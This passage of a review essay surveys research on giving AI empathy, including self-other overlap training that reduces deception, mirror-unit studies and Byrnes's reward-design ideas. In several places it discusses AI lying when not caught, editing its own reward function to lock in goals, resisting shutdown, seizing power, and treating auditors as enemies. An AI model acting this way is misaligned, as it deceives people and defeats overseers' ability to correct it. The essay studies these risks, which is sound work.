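| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
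|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general test of ability stayed level for Mistral, the smallest model, and fell by about 5% for the other two. The effect carried over to a treasure hunt story in the two larger models, which completely stopped deceiving Bob, but Mistral still deceived him more than 99% of the time. A workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that Mistral's deception rate fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the starting rate seems to depend on the details of the test.

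These large effects may have little to do with empathy. If the model were advising itself, the obvious choice would be the room with the expensive object. Training it to process Bob's request like its own would therefore produce the honest answer even if the model placed no value on Bob's interests. Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method with asking the model to be honest. Comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers would show whether the overlap adds anything.

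The overlap measurements are also less clear than the behavioural results. In Gemma, deception fell by 90 percentage points, but the average difference between "self" and "Bob" across one major type of layer did not change. The team then found a reduction in the other major type, the attention layers. Honesty is also different from concern for people, since a model that cared about them might well lie to a burglar to protect them.

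Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) call the method "primarily intuition-driven" in *Artificial Empathy*, and object that it depends on correctly identifying which internal activity represents the self and which represents others. Their alternative takes an agent that has learned its own task and uses it as a template for recognising agents in general. In their experiment, the template agent had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid. A copy then watched an expert travel to one edge of the grid while a decoy wandered at random. The copy tried to predict what would happen next by assuming that something like itself was acting, and was penalised for departing too far from the template.

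Despite the decoy, the copy learned to perform almost as well as the expert it imitated. This is evidence that an AI can use itself as a model for understanding an agent with a different goal. Kuhn and colleagues leave making the AI care about that goal to future work, in which a function would combine the AI's own policy with the other agent's. Someone would have to choose that function, just as Bussmann and colleagues chose β.

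### Mirror-like units in a small network

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for shared representations that develop without a training term that requires them. Wyrick used a simple game in which Frog and Toad move forward together. A player who runs out of energy is in distress and can't move on, which holds up both players. Frog can hop, jump for flies, leap five spaces or give Toad some energy. Wyrick generated about six million game states, wrote a function that labelled each with roughly the best action, and trained small networks to reproduce the labels.

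Wyrick measured how much each unit's average activity rose when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and took the smaller rise as the unit's score. The network's mirror-neuron index is the average score over all its units. In one network, a unit's activity rose from 0.003 to 0.054 for Frog's distress and to 0.039 for Toad's, so its score was about 0.037. Four of the 17 units in that network's first layer responded clearly to both Frog's distress and Toad's.

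The index measures overlap in activity, which the game encourages by marking a distressed player with a 9, whether Frog or Toad, and using lower numbers for everything else a player does. A unit that responds to high numbers will therefore look like a mirror neuron.

The mirror units were almost the only source of excitation for a second-layer unit whose main effect was to make Frog leap, which protects Frog from rough ground and does nothing for Toad. One of the two units that promoted helping took its excitation entirely from units that respond mostly to Toad's distress. The other combined these with mirror units, and Wyrick considers it a counterpart of affective empathy, but its strongest input also came from a unit specialised for Toad. To help Toad, the network mainly had to tell Toad apart from Frog. It helped at all because Wyrick had labelled when helping was the best move.

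### An AI's needs differ from ours

Spillover from one human to another can rely on both having skin that burns. Millidge acknowledges that an AI running in a data centre, with no human body and a mind that can be copied, may have very different experiences. He is still fairly hopeful, because such an AI will learn from human writing and environments and so may represent our experiences well.

An AI that represents human pain well will develop empathy through generalization only if that representation resembles some state of its own, and if it has learned that this state is bad. A language model may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of burns and have no state that resembles being burned. If only failing coding tasks ever lowered its reward, its learned dislike would most naturally generalize to other people's failed coding tasks.

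The experiments avoid this difficulty by making the agents alike. Yoshida and Man give both agents the same network for producing expressions. If a hungry partner looked the way the agent looks when fed, the agent would think its partner was fed. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket but should not conclude that a cat would enjoy it. EMOTE can translate between different goals, but Senadeera and colleagues warn that it works poorly when the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or have no counterpart in them. Both problems are likely when the learner is a machine and the other agent is a person.

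A designer could give the AI more human-like needs, such as a simulated body that can be damaged, in the hope that its concern for itself extends to others. People who had never felt pain still responded to other people's injuries, which suggests that the AI's needs don't have to match ours exactly, so a few general forms of distress might be enough. However, an AI that dislikes damage to itself also has a reason to resist being switched off or altered, and in Wyrick's network the shared distress signal mostly drove self-protection.

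### Learning that continues after training

An AI that keeps learning from its rewards would unlearn the spillover, as Nora did with Sam's hugs. Unlearning requires a learning rate above zero, so a designer can prevent it by freezing the AI's weights (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) when training ends. A frozen value model that gives Sam's hug 0.5 will keep giving it 0.5, however many hugs follow.

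Freezing preserves only the spillover left at that point. If the training data included many of Sam's hugs with no reward, the value would already be close to zero and would stay there. To avoid this, the designer would have to train the value model almost entirely on the AI's own experiences, or leave people's experiences out of the updates. Either way, the designer would be deliberately withholding accurate information from the value model, which might cause mistakes elsewhere.

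Freezing the weights also doesn't stop an AI from learning within a task, for example from notes or the text it is processing. As it builds a more detailed picture of someone's trouble, that trouble may look less like its own, and a frozen value model would then respond to it less. If the company later trains the system further, the correction can resume. Freezing the weights is least attractive for brain-like AI, since an AI that learns as people do would presumably have to keep learning to do its job.

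There is very little evidence on how quickly this happens. In Wyrick's networks, the mirror-neuron index peaked early in training, then fell steadily while performance kept improving. We would expect this decline if better networks separate self from other more sharply, and it suggests that stopping training early might preserve some overlap. But these networks were learning fixed labels rather than correcting predictions of reward, so the decline is only loosely similar to fading concern.

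In another experiment by Carauleanu and colleagues, two simulated agents looked for a goal that only one of them could identify, and the informed agent earned a reward for luring the other to a fake goal. Once it had learned to do this, the team trained it for another 10,000 episodes with the same reward, but added a penalty for differences between its internal activity when the other agent was nearby and when it was not. The agent's behaviour became much more like that of an agent with no incentive to deceive. Overlap between the two patterns of activity can therefore persist despite a contrary reward while a penalty enforces it. The natural next step would be to remove the penalty, keep the reward for deception, and count the episodes before the agent starts luring the other one again. If the deception returned quickly, maintaining the overlap would require continual enforcement.

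### Understanding people in order to use them

Shared representations make an AI better at predicting what people feel, which is a skill a manipulator also needs. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether their models could still say where Bob would look for an object when his beliefs differed from the models' own. Two models remained perfect at this and the third scored 95%. This is reassuring for ordinary usefulness, but the models also kept the ability to track what Bob doesn't know, which they would need to deceive him.

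Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, tested prediction and concern separately. Their agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent predicted its partner's next move and chose its own by a weighted average,

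value = (1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points,

where the researchers set λ between 0 and 1.

With these payoffs, cooperation is the better choice for an agent that looks only one round ahead when λ is greater than (1 + q) ÷ 5, where q is the probability that the partner will cooperate. If λ is 0, the condition never holds, however accurately the agent predicts its partner's choice. Consistent with this, agents in the simulations that learned about their partners but gave no weight to their partners' points mostly defected. The same learning supported lasting cooperation only when λ was high enough. An agent with a negative λ would use the same understanding to lower its partner's points.

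Concern also makes an agent easy to exploit. At λ = 0.5 the condition holds for every value of q, so a short-sighted agent would cooperate even with a partner that is certain to defect, and would get nothing while the partner got 5. Albarracin and colleagues found this pattern when one agent had much more concern than the other. A designer who gave an AI strong concern for everyone would therefore have to consider people who would pretend to suffer to get something from it.

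Millidge's test scenes would therefore have to measure more than whether an AI responds to people's feelings, since a con artist also responds when a victim hesitates. A better test would tell the AI about a person's weakness and give it a task it could finish sooner by exploiting that weakness, without penalty. If the AI accurately predicted the person's distress and exploited the weakness anyway, the overlap would have helped it understand the person's feelings without making it care about them.

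## Designing AI if empathy needs a built-in drive

If empathy needs a built-in drive, a capable brain-like AI will be like a con artist by default. It will learn to predict people's feelings whatever its rewards are, but it will care about them only if its reward function makes them matter. Natural selection gave humans a reward function that does this, but a programmer has to write one for an AI.

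The reward function is a tiny part of the code but has an enormous effect. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the two numbers are swapped, the same program becomes superb at losing. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximize it.

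In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an AI can do difficult things either by imitating people who know how to do them or by searching for whatever actions bring about the result. An imitator picks up people's restraint along with their skills, which is how he explains why language models are not ruthless. A searcher has no such restraint, so if its goal is to make somebody happy, it looks for the surest way to do that, and drugging the person by force may be surer than being kind. One reader objected that companies train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, and that these models might keep the humane goals they got from imitation. Byrnes expects the influence of imitation to fade if a system goes on learning from results for long enough, but neither of them had evidence on how quickly this happens.

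He doesn't think a kind upbringing could replace the drive either. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees lovingly from birth, sometimes with gruesome results. In *Two paths forward* he adds that an AI that keeps learning will eventually settle into whatever habits suit its reward function in the real world, much as grown children drop their parents' rules. Its upbringing would matter more if it did something irreversible early, such as rewriting its own code to lock in its values.

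### Rewarding what an AI believes

Suppose a lie gains an AI 2 points, and its programmers take away 10 whenever they catch it lying. If they catch half of its lies, a lie is worth 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average, and the AI learns to be honest. Once it can get away with nine lies in ten, a lie is worth +1, because the penalty the programmers meant for lying applies only when the AI is caught. Rewarding an AI for happy faces fails in the same way, since the AI can also get smiles by hiding bad news.

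Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does and on the state of the world, and he thinks such rewards eventually teach a capable AI to scheme. A penalty that responded to the AI's own belief that it was lying would give every lie a reward of −8, whether or not anyone caught it. Concern for people likewise needs a reward that depends on how the AI thinks a person is doing.

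The difficulty is finding that belief, because nothing in a learned world model carries the label "Sam is in pain". Genes face the same problem, but programmers can also open up a trained model and look. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July 2026, Byrnes considers three ways to attach labels:

- Programmers could give the AI human-like feelings and train a predictor on them, as he thinks the brain does.
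- They could let it watch videos of people until it has concepts for emotions, then search the model for those concepts and label them.
- They could write the concepts by hand.

He suspects the last option doesn't make sense. The hard part is connecting misery to everything that goes with it, from sobbing to an eviction notice, and the AI has to learn those connections anyway. He leans towards searching the trained model.

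Rewards based on a model's thoughts have a bad reputation among safety researchers. An AI rewarded for believing that Sam is well can also earn the reward by representing his misery in a form that the detector mistakes for well-being. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes a related fear, that such training would ruin the tools auditors use to check whether an AI is scheming. Byrnes thinks the technique can work because the brain's social drives already use a rudimentary version of it. This is limited reassurance, since people are good at persuading themselves that somebody they have neglected is fine.

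Programmers also have to decide whether the detector should keep learning. If they keep training it with new labels, the AI will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving technology it has invented, where the labels no longer mean what the programmers intended. If they stop, the AI's world model will still change, and eventually the patterns that once meant "Sam is in pain" will mean something else. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". He would mostly accept the risks of continued training, since people live with the same risks.

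### Which desires a reward produces

Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) lists five ideas for designing such rewards. One is that rewards can respond to thoughts as well as behaviour. Another is that generalization has to happen before the reward signal, as in the hidden spider example, for the AI to keep caring about Sam's pain when he is out of sight.

He also separates two ways for an AI to end up with the wrong desires. The reward function may reward the wrong thing, as when an AI earns points for code that passes its tests and rewrites the tests. Or the value model may value a new plan differently from the reward function, as when people refuse an addictive drug that would feel good because their value model rates addiction as bad. Some alcoholics take a medicine to help them avoid drinking. An AI might similarly protect its current goals by editing its own reward function, and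 any later correction would come too late.

Desires also differ in whether they concern the distant future or what the AI is doing now. An AI that wants people to end up in control can seize power today and hand it back in a century, but wanting people to remain in control rules that out. Byrnes thinks pride often concerns what someone is doing now, because a person who is proud of being honest feels bad while lying, whatever the outcome.

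The last idea is that rewards can shape desires too much or too little. Too much shaping teaches an AI to exploit every mistake in its reward function, while too little leaves its desires dependent on accidents of early training. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he agrees to vaporize a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know. He would refuse, but an AI that had only lost points for getting caught would have no reason to refuse. At first he attributed much of the difference to pauses in human learning, but in July 2026 he wrote that this was a mistake. Pausing an AI's learning may give it phobias or make it cautious, but the AI would spare the aliens only if believing that they were suffering was itself a punishment.

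### Agents with a stake in each other's needs

The simulations by Yoshida and Man show what such a drive can do when the other individual is easy to read. In the simplest of their three worlds, an agent can only eat its food or pass it on. Selfish agents were bound not to share there, because eating is always better for them.

In the second, more demanding world, a partner is trapped at one end of a row of five squares and the food is at the other, so the free agent has to fetch each meal and carry it across. An agent's energy is ideally 0, and its drive is the square of its energy. The reward is 100 times the fall in the total drive, which again includes half of the partner's. A meal adds 0.1 to the energy of whoever eats it. Feeding a partner at −0.7 lowers the partner's drive from 0.49 to 0.36 and gives a reward of 100 × 0.5 × 0.13 = 6.5. Feeding one at −0.1 gives only 0.5, and feeding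 one already at 0 gives −0.5. Because energy is squared, the agent gains most by feeding a partner whose energy is far below 0.

This reward also keeps the agent from profiting by starving its partner and then feeding it. The agent loses 24.5 when the partner declines from 0 to −0.7, and a full recovery only earns that back. An agent that earned points for every rescue, and lost none when its partner declined, could profit this way.

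In one set of tests, the free agent had to read its partner's hunger from the partner's expression, using a decoder that was either trained on the free agent's own expressions or untrained. The table shows the number of steps both agents survived, averaged over 20 runs.

| What the free agent had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the partner's state | 342 | 295 |
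| A stake in the partner's state | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Surprisingly, giving an agent a stake in its partner's hunger helped even when the decoder was random. Yoshida and Man do not have a full explanation. One possibility is that a random decoder's output still varies with the partner's expression, so an agent that keeps that output low may happen to keep its partner fed. The agent is controlling the output, so its partner benefits only to the extent that the output tracks the partner's hunger.

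In the third world both agents roam a field, and an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. Random accidents also immobilize agents about once in 2,000 steps. Agents with a stake in each other brought food to a stranded partner. Agents without one did not learn to, even though they could have gained from it, since a living partner might have rescued them later. This is therefore better evidence that the coupling matters. But the two agents ran on the same network and learned from pooled experience, so each was helping a near copy of itself. None of the partners could lie, refuse food or want anything else, as people can.

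### An objective for kindness

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes training language models to maximize another individual's reward. The training would work like this:

1. The model answers a message from a person.
2. It then writes the person's next message itself.
3. A program swaps the names, so that this message appears to be the model's own.
4. The model learns from the reward that the message would have earned.

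Hewson reports no experiment and acknowledges that the method assumes people share the model's goals. The method also accounts for only the person in the conversation, so if Nora asks for help humiliating Ahmed, the objective favours helping her.

The reward has a more basic problem. Part of it comes from the system companies use to score a model's answers by how much human raters would approve of them. When that system scores Nora's imagined message, it measures whether she writes like a good assistant, so she could be miserable but polite and still score well. Because the model invents the message, it could also raise its score by imagining a more contented Nora.

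A companion paper, *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024), extends the objective to everyone the model knows of, for all future time, which would include Ahmed. It also adds a plan for teaching models to understand other minds. The sum still discounts the future. If the discount were 1% per step, a harm 1,000 steps away would count for about 0.004% of its full weight.

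### How a sympathy reward goes wrong

People who feel sympathy don't always help, and *Social drives 1* lists many of the ways they fail. An AI with a similar reward could fail in the same ways.

Suppose an AI runs a housing office's inbox and loses 5 points of reward when it reads a desperate letter. Solving the tenant's problem would end the punishment, but the effort would subtract 3 points. Sending all such letters to a folder it never opens would subtract only 0.1, so the AI will do that instead. It could also convince itself that the tenant is exaggerating. Byrnes suggests making it rewarding to pay attention to people, as he thinks it is for humans. The bonus should not depend on the person being unhappy, or the AI would have a reason to keep people unhappy. Yoshida and Man's agents can't look away because the program computes the partner's drive at every step. A designer could copy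 this, but only for people whom the system monitors constantly.

An AI may also pay attention to someone without recognizing them as a person. Byrnes would use ordinary machine learning to detect faces and speech, and let the AI generalize from there. An AI that manages a power grid encounters households as account numbers and may never connect them with people. It would then treat cutting off a street's power in winter like deleting rows from a table. A hospital's AI could see a patient every day and still not recognize her as a person, because she is on a ventilator and can't speak or move her face.

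A looser detector would catch more of these people, but also more things that can't suffer. Byrnes thinks the engineer Blake Lemoine's sympathy was misplaced when he tried to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot. With such a detector, a household robot might spend the family's money on comforting a doll that cries. Animals are a harder case. Byrnes is inclined to tune AI to care only about people, and to rely on people wanting animals treated well. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice from them, but that is weak protection for farm animals.

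Even an AI with sincere concern for people might drug them. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward favours pleasure over misery and gives no weight to consent. A care robot guided only by this reward might slip an antidepressant into a grieving widower's tea, or tell him that his wife is only away. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval usually prevents this in people, because we want to see ourselves as someone who respects others. Hewson hopes to solve the problem by maximizing a person's whole reward function, which presumably includes a desire for freedom, but that works only if the AI estimates the desire correctly. One reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested that an AI should treat its reward as fallible evidence of what is valuable. It would then hesitate to do anything irreversible, such as altering somebody's brain.

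A sympathetic AI also gives people a reason to display emotion. If two patients want the last appointment of the day, an AI receptionist may give it to the one who weeps. A reward based on the AI's beliefs about how people feel is better than one based on their faces, since a capable AI can learn to recognize when someone is faking. But the AI would still favour someone who really gets upset easily over someone in worse trouble who stays calm.

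Finally, copying the human circuit would copy its friend-or-enemy scale. Auditors who interrupt an AI's tasks and engineers who shut it down could end up on the enemy side, because good things stop happening around them. If an auditor reached −0.4 on that scale, with arousal at 0.5 and distress at −0.6, the auditor's distress would give the AI a reward of +0.12.

### What a designer could leave out

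The obvious remedy is to keep the scale from going below zero. Byrnes favours something like this, and would also leave out teenage rebellion and the lust for power. He isn't worried that an AI without spite would let bullies win, because sympathy for the victim is reason enough to stop them.

He thinks that removing spite should leave compassion intact, because separate groups of cells probably handle the two. Sympathy and the wish for approval are harder to separate because they share a circuit, though a designer could still do so through training. An AI that only watches videos of people can learn sympathy, but it gets no practice at being liked because nobody in the videos is thinking about it.

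If an AI recognizes feelings in others with a predictor trained on its own feelings, an AI designed without spite may not notice when Nora feels it. Byrnes suggests allowing a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or labelling the concept some other way. The same problem affects an AI's own needs. The decoder in Yoshida and Man's agents learns what hunger looks like from the agent's own hunger, so a designer who removed hunger and pain to eliminate selfish motives would also remove the examples of hunger the decoder learns from.

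Approval is the most difficult choice. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) distinguish people's desire for a good reputation from their sense that they should meet others' expectations even when they gain nothing by it. Somebody with only the first would be content with appearing to follow the rules. Byrnes fears that an AI trained to please a particular person would become like this, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He prefers a less direct route, in which an AI that hates being confused and loves working things out might come to admire people who do the same, and then take pride in telling the truth. He bases this partly on his own temperament, and admits that nobody who knew algorithms but not humans would propose anything so convoluted.

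### Copying an imperfect and poorly understood original

Nobody has found the human circuit, and Byrnes doubts that neuroscientists will work out all of it. He hopes that a fifth of the circuitry might account for most of our social behaviour. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* also describes studying how the brain's hardwired parts steer its learning as a promising source of ideas for AI. But copying only part of the circuitry weakens the safety argument. If an AI were like a human in every respect, we could predict its behaviour from ours. To predict the behaviour of an AI with some of our drives, no human childhood and perhaps ten times as many neurons, we would need a theory, which does not yet exist, of how drives and experience combine to produce morals.

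Even a perfect copy of human empathy would inherit our partiality. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that we should expect no more of a general AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals, whose behaviour is acceptable almost always and to almost everyone. The exceptions matter more for a widely used AI. If it made a billion decisions a day and 99.99% were acceptable, 100,000 would not be. Byrnes replies that designers needn't copy humans exactly. For example, they can use software to control whose approval an AI seeks, whereas parents can't control whom their teenagers admire.

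The hardest objection is that human decency may depend on people having roughly equal power. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feels ashamed. A vastly more capable AI might find the idea of getting caught absurd. On reflection, he thinks fear of getting caught isn't his main motive, since he would be ashamed of a lie that nobody minded and is happy to annoy people when he is sure he is right. He concludes that some motives can persist despite an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designer sets them up correctly.

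A strong sympathy drive might also weaken an AI's respect for social norms. Without breaking any rule, the AI could nudge society over decades towards accepting permanent sedation. Byrnes answers that an AI with enough foresight to do this could also notice the pattern and object to it. He argues that some level of sympathy must have an effect without overwhelming everything else, but he doesn't know what that level is.

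For now he would rather have such an AI think about the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it finds than act on its own. This is his favourite plan, though he hates it and expects it to fail. The AI could put off some of the changes that could break its values, because it would be reasoning about new technologies before anyone built them. But hard thinking about philosophy might by itself change what the AI means by a person or by suffering.
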